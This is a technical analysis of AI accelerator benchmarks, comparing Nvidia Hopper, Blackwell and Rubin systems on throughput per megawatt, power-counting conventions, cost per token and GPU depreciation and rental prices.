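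Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports the first results that Nvidia published, which are for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| | GB300 NVL72 | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 | 24x |
| Agents per GPU | 57.5 | 1.4 | 41x |

The 24x gain per megawatt is larger than the 15x that Nvidia reports in AgentX for the same machines and model. Both figures put Blackwell's advantage on agents above tenfold, so that advantage is unlikely to be the product of one unusual test. But the H200 serves only 1.4 agents per GPU, so this comparison also measures the old system near the end of its curve. A looser responsiveness target would probably reduce the ratio.

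Agents are a more practical unit than tokens for a company that needs to know how many developers it can support. However, an agent waiting for a tool uses little computing power, so agents per megawatt is hard to convert into joules per token. AgentPerf's figures also imply about 0.94 kilowatts per GB300 GPU, well below the chip's rated 1.4 kilowatts, so it cannot be using rated power. Its results therefore aren't directly comparable with AgentX's, which are based on provisioned megawatts.

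AgentPerf has since added Rubin. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* includes a setup for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on eight Rubin GPUs, four for prefill and four for decode. It gives the software version, number format and full launch command, so others with access to the hardware can repeat the test. Eight GPUs are a ninth of a rack, which suggests this smaller model doesn't need the whole 72-GPU network.

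### Which speeds matter in practice

There are good reasons to compare machines at high speeds. An agent that makes 100 consecutive model calls, each producing 444 tokens, spends about 15 minutes generating text at 50 tokens per second, and less than 5 minutes at 160. If a programmer is waiting for the result, the faster service is worth paying for. Live voice assistants also need very fast responses. SemiAnalysis takes the success of premium fast modes as evidence that customers pay for speed, and reports that Xiaomi and Z.ai use TileRT for high-speed versions of their models.

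For such services, the ratio at equal speed is the right one, because results at a slower speed are of little use to an operator who must deliver 160 tokens per second. If the old machine cannot reach the required speed, even a very large multiplier may understate the benefit.

But much work doesn't need such speeds. Quilici and colleagues say high throughput matters more than response time for batch processing and very long-running agents. An agent that works overnight gains little from finishing two hours earlier. For these jobs, MLPerf's offline gains of about 1.8x per GPU are a better guide than the 30x gain per megawatt.

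Operators can also avoid the least efficient points on the old machine's curve. Few would run Kimi K3 on GB300 at one request per GPU if customers would accept a slower reply or a smaller model. Replacing those machines with Rubin would then cut energy use by far less than a factor of 11, because the GB300s would never have run the work that way.

Many operators sell both fast and slow services, so their average gain depends on the mix. Suppose the operator of the two invented machines generates 90% of its tokens at 10 tokens per second per user and 10% at 90. On the old machines, the fast tenth takes as much machine time as the other nine-tenths. The new machine is 2.1 times as productive for the slow work and 11 times as productive for the fast work, so the operator needs 3.5 times fewer machines overall. A small share of fast work can raise the average gain considerably, but the average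 stays far below the multiplier for the fast work.

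## From chip watts to data-centre megawatts

The gain per megawatt depends on which power the comparison counts. Nvidia and a server maker give figures from 1.4 to 4.3 kilowatts per Rubin GPU, because some figures cover only a rack under power management and others cover a whole site, including cooling and storage. In one benchmark comparison of Rubin with GB300, the published result is 11x per kilowatt, but the same token output gives 25x with a different power figure for Rubin.

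### From the chip to the grid

The GPUs account for about 70% of the power that a site reserves for a GB200 NVL72 rack. Nvidia rates the 72 GPUs at 1.2 kilowatts each, or 86 kilowatts in total. Sun puts a GB200 superchip, a board with two of these GPUs and a Grace processor, at up to 2.7 kilowatts. The rack's 36 superchips therefore need up to 97 kilowatts, of which the Grace processors and their memory take 11. Nvidia says sites usually reserve 125 kilowatts for the whole rack. The other 28 kilowatts cover network switches, fans and losses in power conversion, plus any safety margin.

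Power is lost in conversion because the grid supplies high-voltage alternating current, while a chip needs direct current at about one volt. *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 5*, a Korean blog post from valley.town on the rack's design, describes three conversion steps. In the first, shelves of power supplies turn alternating current into 50-volt direct current. If each step passed on 97% of the power, the chips would receive 91% of what entered the rack.

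Outside the rack, pumps, chillers and cooling towers use power to remove the heat, and transformers lose some power. Engineers summarise this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. In an illustrative budget for a 100-megawatt site, Nvidia assigns 20 megawatts to facility overhead, which implies a PUE of 1.25. Another 10 megawatts are lost in the racks, and failures, restarts and saving checkpoints make 10 more unavailable, which leaves 60 megawatts for AI work.

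PUE counts losses inside the racks and the power used by server fans as computing power rather than overhead, so removing fans can make a site's PUE worse while saving energy. For example, a site that uses 100 kilowatts for its servers, including 10 for fans, and 20 for everything else has a PUE of 1.2. If liquid cooling eliminates the fans without increasing power use elsewhere, total power falls from 120 to 110 kilowatts, but the PUE rises to 1.22.

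The table shows how much power per GPU has risen since Hopper.

| System | GPUs | Chip rating | Server or rack rating | Server or rack power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 server | 8 | 0.7 kW | 10.2 kW | 1.3 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 1.2 kW | 120–140 kW | 1.7–1.9 kW |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 1.4 kW | 120–140 kW | 1.7–1.9 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, lower setting | 72 | 1.8 kW | about 190 kW | 2.6 kW |
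| Vera Rubin NVL72, higher setting | 72 | 2.3 kW | 227 kW | 3.15 kW |

The Hopper rating is for Nvidia's own servers. The approximate GB300 range comes from valley.town. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia's documentation gives 227 kilowatts at "MaxP", the highest power setting, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for the same figure. The cloud company Spheron attributes the 190-kilowatt figure for the lower setting, "MaxQ", to the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo. Kuo's estimate for the higher setting was 230 kilowatts, close to Nvidia's 227, so the lower estimate is probably about right too.

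Rubin also needs this much power outside the large rack. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* puts an eight-GPU Rubin server at about 24 kilowatts, or 3 kilowatts per GPU.

From the H100 server to the Vera Rubin rack, the chip's power rating rose 3.3-fold, but the whole machine's power per GPU rose only 2.5-fold. The chip accounts for 55% of the rating in the older machine and 73% in the newer one. Dividing by chip power therefore understates the newer generations' advantage over Hopper. For example, in Nvidia's September 2025 server test, the GB300's lead over the H200 was 2.6x per watt of chip rating and 3.4x to 4x per watt of server or rack rating. The true gain may be larger, because the Hopper rating leaves out the switches between servers, while the NVL72 rating includes the NVLink switches.

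### What "per megawatt" can mean

Makers give chips and racks power ratings so that engineers can size the wiring and cooling. Nvidia's glossary defines such a rating as "not a prediction of observed workload power". A site then provisions power for each rack, usually based on the rating. The average power metered during a run is normally lower than both the rated and the provisioned power, while the power the site takes from the grid also includes cooling and distribution losses.

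The InferenceX benchmark initially used provisioned power for the whole site. Chen, Patel and Nishball add up the power ratings of the GPUs, processors, network and other equipment, then include a typical allowance for cooling and electrical losses. Because decode draws less than the rated power, they initially declined to publish joules per token. According to SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token*, the benchmark now also reports energy measured by the accelerators' own sensors. These readings cover only the chips.

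InferenceX's provisioned and measured figures for energy per token can differ widely for a single run. For the B200, the provisioned figure is based on 2.17 kilowatts of site power per GPU, although Nvidia rates the chip at 1 kilowatt. If the chip draws half its rating during decode, the provisioned figure is more than four times the measured one. Both figures are valid, but comparing one system's provisioned energy with another's measured energy gives a meaningless ratio.

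MLPerf Power is the stricter measurement standard. *MLPerf Power* (2024) describes common rules for systems from microwatt sensors to megawatt clusters. For data-centre tests, MLCommons reports the average power of the entire system, measured at the wall while the benchmark runs. Its *Benchmark Suite Results* states that MLCommons does not validate any chip or power-supply ratings that submitters mention.

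MLPerf Power covers only the computing equipment. The cloud operator SMC measured its immersion-cooled H100 servers at the racks' power shelves and reported results about 30% better than those of air-cooled H100 systems. Better cooling therefore improved results about as much as some chip upgrades do. Because MLPerf excludes the data centre's cooling plant, SMC estimated the plant's effect from the facility's PUE, but MLCommons has not verified that estimate.

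Artificial Analysis seems to use something close to measured power in AgentPerf. Its results imply 0.94 kilowatts per GB300 GPU and 0.54 kilowatts per H200, which are 67% and 77% of the ratings for the chips alone, excluding the rest of the machine.

The basis for the power figures in MLPerf Endpoints is harder to establish. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* lists throughput, waiting times and interactivity as measurements but mentions no power meter. Each result that Nvidia cites has an "operating power", but Nvidia's technical post describes the comparison as throughput per kilowatt of provisioned power, which Koparkar shortens to "throughput per watt".

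### The power behind the 11x

The Rubin entry in MLPerf Endpoints counts 100.89 kilowatts for 32 GPUs. A full rack has 72 GPUs and a maximum rating of 227 kilowatts, and 32/72 of 227 is 100.89 to two decimal places, so the entry's figure almost certainly comes from the rack's rating and not from a measurement.

The GB300 entry cannot have the same basis, because its 1.25 kilowatts per GPU is less than the rating of the chip alone. Either the GPUs ran with a lower power limit or the submitter entered an expected draw. For 72 GPUs, this comes to 90 kilowatts. Nvidia gives the same figure for a GB200 rack under DSX MaxLPS, its power-management system, but this may be a coincidence.

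The next table recalculates Rubin's lead with other power figures. Throughput stays the same in every row, with Rubin ahead by 28x per GPU.

| Power counted | Rubin, 32 GPUs | GB300, 48 GPUs | Rubin's lead per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 100.89 kW | 60 kW | 11x |
| Full rack ratings | 100.89 kW | 80–93 kW | 15x–17x |
| Chip ratings only | 74 kW | 67 kW | 17x |
| Rubin under MaxLPS, GB300 as published | 45 kW | 60 kW | 25x |

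On consistent ratings, Rubin's lead is larger than the one Nvidia advertises, but using measured power could reduce it. The GB300s were serving only one request per GPU and may have drawn much less than their rating. *From Servers to Sites* gives a range of 40% to 60% of chip rating for decode. If the GB300s drew 40% and the busier Rubin GPUs drew 60%, the lead would be 11x per measured chip watt.

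A lead of this size remains large under any of these conventions. Rubin's gains of about 2x per GPU over GB300 in several MLPerf tests depend more on which convention is used. Going by the rack ratings, a Rubin GPU needs 1.6 to 1.9 times as much power as one in a GB300 rack, so a 2x gain per GPU is only 1.06x to 1.23x per watt. At Rubin's lower power setting, the gain per watt would be 1.3x to 1.5x if throughput did not fall. With the power figures from the Endpoints entries, Rubin would need 2.5 times as much power per GPU, and a 2x gain per GPU would be a loss of about 20% per watt.

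The nearly 2x gain that SemiAnalysis found at moderate response speeds is already a per-megawatt figure. At these rack ratings, it corresponds to a gain of roughly 3x to 3.6x per GPU.

### Power management sold as efficiency

A site that reserves peak power for every rack usually has some left over, since racks seldom peak at the same moment. In one of Nvidia's examples, 170 kilowatts of a 540-kilowatt budget go unused. Nvidia's DSX MaxLPS ("Maximum Land Power Shell") monitors what the GPUs and racks draw, lowers the power limits of those that need less, and lets others use the freed power. Nvidia projects that, combined with suitable site planning, it will fit up to 40% more Rubin GPUs into the same power budget.

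In Nvidia's tests, MaxLPS cut the provisioned power of a GB200 rack running Kimi-K2.5 from 125 to 90 kilowatts, and of a Vera Rubin rack running DeepSeek-R1 from 136 to 101 kilowatts, without reducing throughput. With the same power supply, a site could therefore hold 39% more GB200 racks or 35% more Vera Rubin racks. The Vera Rubin baseline of 136 kilowatts is far below the rack's maximum rating of 227 kilowatts, so it must already reflect the workload or a lower power setting.

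Most of this gain does not reduce the energy per token. Suppose a site has 1,250 kilowatts for GB200 racks, each of which draws 90 kilowatts in practice. If the site reserves 125 kilowatts per rack, it can hold 10 racks, which together draw 900 kilowatts. With MaxLPS it can hold 13, which draw 1,170 kilowatts. Output and consumption both rise by 30%, so the measured energy per token is unchanged. Provisioned energy per token falls by 23%, because the same reserved power supports more racks.

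That helps an operator who cannot get a larger grid connection, but it doesn't lower the electricity bill per token, and it would mislead anyone using throughput per megawatt to forecast electricity demand. Tom's Hardware described a related Nvidia feature, DSX Boost, as offering either about 30% lower power consumption or 30% more GPUs per megawatt. An operator who chooses more GPUs uses the power that the first option would have saved.

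MaxLPS does include some techniques that save energy, such as power profiles that run the GPU at more efficient settings. On 1,000-watt B200s, Nvidia reports power savings of up to 15% for a performance loss of at most 3%. A 15% saving with a 3% loss cuts the energy per operation by 12%. Cooling with water at 45°C also lets a site run its chillers less often. Nvidia notes that a site in a cool location such as Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year.

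Performance per watt in the GB200 test rose about 1.5x, slightly more than the 1.39x from fitting in more racks. The remaining 8% might be a real efficiency gain or rounding. For Vera Rubin, the reported gain is 1.3x to 1.4x, with no apparent improvement beyond that from fitting in more racks.

The projection of 40% is plausible for inference. Nvidia's product page lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site with MaxLPS, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU including all overhead. If every rack drew its maximum rated power, the racks alone would need 126 megawatts. At the 101 kilowatts per rack from Nvidia's test, they would need 56 megawatts, which fits within the 60 megawatts that Nvidia's site budget leaves for AI work. Supermicro budgets much more conservatively, with 1,152 GPUs in a 5-megawatt site, or 4.3 kilowatts per GPU. Its 16 racks would use 3.6 megawatts at full rating, leaving 1.4 megawatts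 for cooling, storage, networking and reserves.

Training leaves less power to reclaim because it keeps the GPUs closer to their limits. The full 40% also requires a site built for 45°C cooling, and Nvidia advises operators to size each rack's wiring and cooling for its peak. If many racks need their peak power at once, the software has to limit the power to some of them, so replies may slow down when demand is highest.

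The control software is still a developer preview, and Nvidia advises against using it in production outside authorised collaborations. The customer trial tests whether four GB200 or GB300 racks can produce more output than three within the same power limit. Nvidia's *Inference power pilot* tells operators to treat their chosen ratio as a starting point and to check throughput and response times themselves.

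Since MaxLPS also works on Blackwell racks, a comparison between generations should include its benefit only if both sides use it. In *NVIDIA says Vera Rubin boosts AI throughput per megawatt*, Mitchell (2026) reported the 40% benefit alongside Nvidia's claim of up to 30x over GB300. Multiplying the two would give up to 42x, but only in comparison with GB300 racks that don't use a similar power-saving method.

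Nvidia's tests also suggest that Rubin is more efficient in inference than rack ratings imply. Under MaxLPS, the Vera Rubin rack needed only 12% more power than the GB200 rack. If that held for equal workloads, a 2x gain per GPU over the GB200 would be a 1.8x gain per watt. This is only a rough indication because the two racks ran different models, but buyers should ask for metered results before dismissing a twofold gain per GPU.

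### Idle machines and partial load

Benchmarks usually load a machine more steadily than customers do. In the original InferenceMAX tests, a new request replaced each finished one, so the number in progress stayed constant and the GPUs never waited for work. A live service has quiet hours, and its operator needs spare machines for sudden peaks and breakdowns. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) points out that the same cluster can deliver very different amounts of output depending on how it is configured and used.

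An idle machine still draws power, so energy per token rises as the load falls. For example, a hypothetical rack draws 60 kilowatts when idle and 120 kilowatts at full load, where it produces 1 million tokens per second. The site reserves 130 kilowatts for it.

| Load | Tokens per second | Power drawn | Measured energy per token | Provisioned energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 120 kW | 0.12 J | 0.13 J |
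| 50% | 500,000 | 90 kW | 0.18 J | 0.26 J |
| 25% | 250,000 | 75 kW | 0.30 J | 0.52 J |

At a quarter of full load, the rack's measured energy per token is 2.5 times as high as at full load, and its provisioned energy per token is four times as high. A difference in load between two sites can outweigh a 2x difference in efficiency between their chips.

If the old and new machines run at the same load and have the same proportion of idle power, the ratio of their energy per token does not change. However, an upgrade can lower the load. Suppose the operator replaces this rack with one that produces twice as many tokens at the same power, while demand stays at 1 million tokens per second. The new rack runs at half load and draws 90 kilowatts, so energy per token falls by 25%, compared with 50% if there were enough demand to fill the machine. Operators can recover part of the lost saving by consolidating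 work on fewer racks and switching the others off, or by running batch jobs in quiet hours.

Few operators publish measurements that separate idle from active power. Google did in its 2025 accounting for Gemini, and attributed about a tenth of the energy per prompt to idle machines. That share is modest, but Google can move work around a very large fleet, and smaller operators probably find it harder to keep their machines busy. Nvidia's site budget, which is illustrative rather than measured, assigns 10 of every 100 megawatts to failures, restarts and checkpoints. Short benchmark runs leave out these losses, which include the energy used to repeat work after a failure.

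## From energy to cost per token

At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity accounts for about 7% of the cost of producing tokens on a GB300 NVL72. Hardware probably accounts for most of the rest, so a tenfold gain in tokens per joule does not by itself make tokens ten times cheaper. Nvidia's cost multipliers also depend on what the old and new machines cost to own or rent.

### What goes into the cost

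An operator pays for an accelerator every hour, whether or not customers are using it:

cost per million tokens = (A + H + E × p) / (0.0036 × T × u)

A is the hourly capital charge, H the hourly cost of hosting and staff, E the power in kilowatts and p the price of a kilowatt-hour. T is the throughput in tokens per second at full load, and u is the share of that throughput that customers use. The factor 0.0036 converts tokens per second into millions of tokens per hour.

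The capital charge spreads the purchase price P over a lifetime of n years, with financing at a yearly rate r:

A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / 8,760

For example, an accelerator that costs $50,000, including its share of the rack, and is financed at 10% has a capital charge of $1.31 an hour over six years, $1.51 over five and $2.30 over three. Halving the assumed lifetime from six years to three raises the capital charge by 75%. Halving u doubles the cost per token, because this formula treats every cost as fixed.

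SemiAnalysis publishes enough data to check the formula on a real system. A GB300 NVL72 ran GLM 5.3, a successor to GLM-5, on the AgentX coding sessions. At 130 tokens per second per user, it processed 17,187 tokens per second per chip at $0.037 per million tokens. Each chip therefore processed 61.9 million tokens an hour, which implies an hourly cost of $2.29 per chip. SemiAnalysis's GB300 hardware page lists $2.31 for a very large cloud company that owns its chips, which matches apart from rounding. The listed rate covers the server, power, rented data-centre space and the cost of capital.

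The same run produced 8.1 million tokens per second per megawatt, with each chip using 2.12 kilowatts. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs $0.17 per chip per hour, which is only 7% of the cost per token. Electricity would make up half of the cost per token if its price rose to about $1 per kilowatt-hour.

Efficiency saves somewhat more than this, because data centres usually charge for space by the kilowatt. At an assumed $130 per kilowatt per month, hosting a GB300 would cost another $0.38 an hour. Electricity and hosting would then make up about a quarter of the total, and halving the chip's power would save about 12%.

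Hourly costs differ much more between generations. The table uses the ownership rates from SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* and the Rubin estimate from Ibarra and colleagues.

| Accelerator | Hourly cost to own | Relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.17 | 1x |
| H200 | $1.22 | 1.04x |
| AMD MI355X | $1.50 | 1.3x |
| B200 | $1.73 | 1.5x |
| GB200 | $1.86 | 1.6x |
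| B300 | $2.26 | 1.9x |
| GB300 | $2.31 | 2.0x |
| Rubin | $3.57 | 3.1x |

A high enough price can cancel an efficiency gain. In 2024, Patel and Nishball judged that the older A100 had been cheaper for inference than the H100, because Nvidia had raised the price far more than the memory bandwidth.

### Four cents for which million?

The $0.037 is not the cost of a million generated tokens. The throughput used to calculate it must include input tokens, mostly cached, because the roughly 48 users would together receive only about 6,240 tokens per second, far fewer than the 17,187 listed for a single chip. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* states that its server throughput includes cached input too.

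The median DeepSeek V4 request on AgentX involved about 214 tokens for each one generated. If the ratio was similar for GLM 5.3 requests, a million generated tokens would cost about $8. The true figure is probably lower, because some replies are far longer than the median. SemiAnalysis also warns that when prefill and decode run on separate chips, its cost figures may count only one of the two groups of chips.

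Providers charge different prices for input and output tokens. Crusoe, a cloud company, sold DeepSeek-R1 at 36 tokens per second per user for $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens. Patel and colleagues estimated that Crusoe's costs were at most $0.226 per million input tokens and $2.955 per million output tokens, assuming well-tuned H200s and no cached input. The gross margins would be up to 83% on input and 45% on output.

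Those margins leave out downtime and idle capacity. A request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would sell for 1.62 cents and cost the provider 0.48 cents, so the provider would break even if it sold only 29% of its capacity. If it sold half its capacity, it would profit on the request as a whole but lose money on the output tokens.

### Short of money or short of power

The chip with the lowest cost per token may not have the highest throughput per megawatt. SemiAnalysis also compared Nvidia's B300 with AMD's MI355X on GLM 5.3 at 82 tokens per second per user.

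| | B300 | MI355X |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens/s per chip | 18,357 | 17,397 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.034 | $0.024 |
| Tokens/s per megawatt | 9.66 million | 8.32 million |

Tokens from the B300 cost 43% more than tokens from the AMD chips, but B300s produce 16% more tokens per megawatt. The AMD chips are the better choice for an operator who can get as much power as it wants, as long as its software runs equally well on them.

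With only one megawatt available, the more efficient B300s would produce 4.8 billion more tokens an hour than the MI355Xs and cost about $470 an hour more to own. They would earn back that extra cost only if the additional tokens sold for more than about 10 cents per million, four times what tokens cost to produce on the MI355X.

Nvidia's emphasis on throughput per megawatt assumes that power is limited. Koparkar writes that, in that case, throughput per megawatt determines revenue and cost per token determines the profit margin. Quilici and colleagues agree that power is a harder constraint than money for the leading AI labs, which seem able to raise almost any amount. For a smaller company renting a few servers, money is usually the harder constraint.

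The relevant multiplier depends on whether an operator is short of power, chips or money. In the November test with Kimi K3, Rubin's lead over GB300 was 11x per kilowatt and 28x per GPU. Since a Rubin GPU costs about 1.5 times as much per hour, its lead per dollar was about 19x.

Software can affect cost per token more than the price of the hardware does. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* reports that Nvidia's chips were up to five times cheaper per token than AMD's at 150 tokens per second per user when both ran SGLang. Even if AMD had given its chips away, their tokens would have cost more because of power, hosting and other operating costs, which must therefore exceed a fifth of the MI355X's total cost. The comparison in which the MI355X was cheaper probably includes results from AMD's ATOM software.

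### 35x cheaper, twice

Nvidia has claimed a 35-fold reduction in cost per token for each of two successive generations. For GB300 over Hopper, Nvidia attributed this to a gain of up to 50x per megawatt. For Rubin over GB300, the claimed gain per megawatt was only up to 30x, so the cost reduction is smaller than the efficiency gain in the first comparison and larger in the second.

Throughput per GPU appears in both gains, so one can convert between them without knowing it:

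gain per dollar = gain per megawatt × power ratio / hourly cost ratio

Each ratio divides the new chip's figure by the old chip's. For the first pair, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives 1.37 kilowatts per H100, including its share of server and cooling power, so the GB300-to-H100 power ratio is 1.55.

| Claim per megawatt | Basis | Power ratio | Hourly cost ratio | Implied gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
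| GB300 over Hopper, 50x | owned at large volume | 1.55 | 1.97 | 39x |
| GB300 over Hopper, 50x | rented at retail prices | 1.55 | 2.81 | 28x |
| Rubin over GB300, 30x | SemiAnalysis' estimates | about 1.4 | 1.51 | about 28x |
| Rubin over GB300, 30x | rack ratings | 1.6–1.9 | 1.51 | 32x–37x |

The first pair of claims is roughly consistent for a company that owns the hardware. The two claims would match exactly if a GB300 cost 2.2 times as much per hour as an H100, but at SemiAnalysis' rates it costs 2.0 times as much. Over five years, including power and hosting, the 2.2 ratio means $8.2 million for a GB300 rack and $3.7 million for 72 H100s. SemiAnalysis' rates put the rack at $7.3 million. A customer paying retail rates of $5.00 an hour for a GB300 and $1.78 for an H100 would see a smaller gain than Nvidia advertises.

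*Inference Economics*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, gives figures that it attributes to Nvidia. An H200 costs $1.41 an hour and generates 90 tokens per second, while a GB300 costs $2.65 an hour and generates 6,000. The GB300 therefore has 67 times the throughput at 1.9 times the price, or 35 times the throughput per dollar. The arithmetic works, but 90 tokens per second is very low output for a whole H200 at that price.

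Converting Rubin's gain per megawatt into a gain per dollar depends on how much power it draws relative to GB300. At 300 tokens per second per user, Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin's lead over GB300 at 5.4x per megawatt and about 5x per dollar. With their hourly costs of $3.57 for Rubin and $2.36 for GB300, this implies that Rubin draws about 1.4 times as much power. On that basis, a 30x lead per megawatt would be about 28x per dollar.

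Nvidia's two Rubin figures would then match only if the new rack cost about $8.9 million over five years. At Ibarra and colleagues' rates, it would cost $11.3 million, compared with $7.4 million for GB300 at their slightly higher July rate. If Nvidia instead used the full rack rating for Rubin's power, the larger power ratio would make 35x plausible at the estimated prices. The two "up to" figures may also come from different response speeds.

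In October 2025, Nvidia claimed that GB200 had 15x lower cost per token than the H200 and 10x higher throughput per megawatt. These two figures are harder to reconcile. For both to hold at the 2026 ownership rates, GB200 would have to use 2.3 times as much power per GPU as the H200, but rack and server ratings imply only 1.3 to 1.5 times as much. The two figures almost certainly come from different operating points or much older prices.

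Nvidia forecast that Rubin would deliver a 10x gain per megawatt over Blackwell and cut the cost per token to a tenth. When CoreWeave's measurements reached the 10x gain per megawatt, Ibarra and colleagues put the improvement in cost per token at nearly 8x. At speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, GB200 running current software cost only about 1.5 times as much per token as Rubin.

Measured cost gains over Hopper also vary with speed. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* compares the two generations in FP8:

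| Tokens/s per user | GB200, per million tokens | H100, per million tokens | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | $0.082 | $0.59 | 7x |
| 77 | $0.091 | $1.45 | 16x |
| 100 | $0.11 | $2.18 | 20x |

On agent sessions with Qwen3.5, Quilici and colleagues put the B300 in FP4 at 12 times the H100's performance per dollar. An operator moving from Hopper to Blackwell with models like these is therefore safer planning for a gain of roughly 7x to 20x than for 35x. A service that needs very fast responses may save more.

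### Five million dollars in, seventy-five million out

In October 2025, Nvidia said that a $5 million investment in a GB200 NVL72 could generate $75 million in token revenue from DeepSeek-R1, which it called a 15x return on investment. Its announcement did not include the assumed token price, hardware lifetime or utilisation. The $75 million is revenue, not profit, although running costs are small by comparison. Electricity for a 125-kilowatt rack would cost about $88,000 a year.

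Later figures make it possible to reconstruct the claim. SemiAnalysis' cost for GB200 at 54 tokens per second per user implies a throughput of about 6,300 tokens per second per GPU, counting input and output. Crusoe's prices average $1.80 per million tokens when there are eight input tokens for each output token. At that throughput and price, a full rack would earn about $26 million a year and reach $75 million in just under three years.

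That result requires customers to buy every token the rack can produce, at a constant price. At half utilisation, reaching $75 million would take nearly six years. If the rack sold every token but the price halved every year, it would earn about $50 million in five years and never reach $75 million. Prices are likely to fall, because $1.80 is about 22 times what the tokens cost to produce on GB200, and competitors can buy the same rack.

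Rental prices also cast doubt on Nvidia's $75 million figure. Over an assumed five years, it comes to about $24 per GPU-hour, while the newer GB300 rents for $5.00 at retail. If operators could count on $24, they would bid rents up far above $5.00. Nvidia's figure is possible for a busy service with loyal customers, but it is a poor forecast for the average buyer.

### How fast an old chip loses its value

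If new machines produce tokens much more cheaply, old ones should quickly become worthless. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2025 that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, you couldn't give Hoppers away. Patel and colleagues recall that he also called himself the "chief revenue destroyer".

Later that year, the investor Michael Burry argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by depreciating AI chips over too many years. A company that spreads the cost of a $50,000 accelerator evenly over six years records an expense of $8,333 a year, but over three years it would record twice as much. Nvidia replied that its customers' schedules of four to six years reflected how long they used the chips, and that A100s from 2020 were still heavily used.

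Huang's remark would be close to the truth if Blackwell were plentiful. If competition pushed the price of DeepSeek-R1 tokens down to their cost on GB200, an H100 running at 54 tokens per second per user would bring in about 16 cents an hour. Electricity would cost 11 cents of that, leaving too little for hosting. At 77 tokens per second per user, the H100 would bring in 7 cents an hour, which wouldn't cover its electricity.

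The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most observers had expected Hopper rents to fall as Blackwell arrived, and financial analysts had criticised depreciating GPUs over six years. The price history below, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, shows the middle half of surveyed prices.

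| Period | One-year H100 contract, per hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

Later figures do not suggest that H100 prices collapsed. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) reports single H100 cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), updated in November, puts the median on-demand price near $3.39. Both sources come from companies that rent out GPUs, and on-demand prices are normally higher than contract prices, so these figures can't simply be added to the table.

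SemiAnalysis attributes the increase mainly to demand from AI agents, open-weight models and image and video generation. Memory prices had also risen four- to fivefold in a year, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some operators therefore postponed new installations, leaving more customers competing for existing chips. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) likewise describes tokens becoming more valuable to users even as they became much cheaper to produce.

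A shortage explains why the H100 kept its value but does not fully explain why Blackwell cost so little more. SemiAnalysis' composite index lists the H100 at $2.82 an hour and the B200 at $3.68, or 30% more. A renter who could get five times as many tokens from a B200 should be willing to pay up to about five times the rent.

Many renters probably cannot get such a gain. Some train models, and SemiAnalysis says the H100 can still offer the best value for that. Others run small models at modest speeds, or would have to adapt their software. Average rents also respond slowly, since most capacity is under long contracts. On Amazon's short-notice market, by contrast, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s, about five times the index price of an H100.

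The rental price gap between generations has also both narrowed and widened. According to the investor Tunguz, the B200's premium over the H200 fell to $0.28 an hour in November 2025, when supply was ample, then rose to $1.80 in 2026. Tunguz reads the wider gap as a sign that older chips lose value when new models need newer designs. An H200 can therefore lose value relative to a B200 even while its own rent rises.

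So far, the evidence supports the longer depreciation schedules for Hopper. SemiAnalysis, which also helps customers find GPUs to rent, reports that some H100 contracts signed two or three years earlier were renewed at the same price, and that some renewals run to 2028. Owners will have rented out those chips for about five years or more. The same lifetime is less certain for accelerators bought at 2026 prices, because their owners need rents to stay high after the supply of GB300 and Rubin grows.

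## What changes in the models contribute

Accelerator benchmarks normally run the same model on the machines being compared, so a chip maker's claimed efficiency gain excludes any gain from better models. Model improvements can contribute more than hardware improvements. Between May 2024 and May 2025, Google cut the energy of a typical Gemini prompt 33-fold and attributed a factor of 23 to improvements in its models. Across the market, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, and better hardware probably explains less than half of that.

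### Two models on the same chips

DeepSeek-R1, which MLPerf still used in September 2026, activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. The dense Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion, so it needs 10.9 times as many operations per token.

The energy saving matches that ratio only at very small and very large batch sizes. The table shows the results of the decode formula for eight B200s running in FP8 at rated power. The calculation leaves out the KV cache and communication, and is based on the assumption that each request is routed to experts independently of the others.

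| Batch size | Weights read per step, Llama | Weights read per step, DeepSeek-R1 | J/token, Llama | J/token, DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 405 GB | 37 GB | 51 | 4.6 | 10.9x |
| 32 | 405 GB | about 430 GB | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.9x |
| 256 | 405 GB | 671 GB | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.6x |
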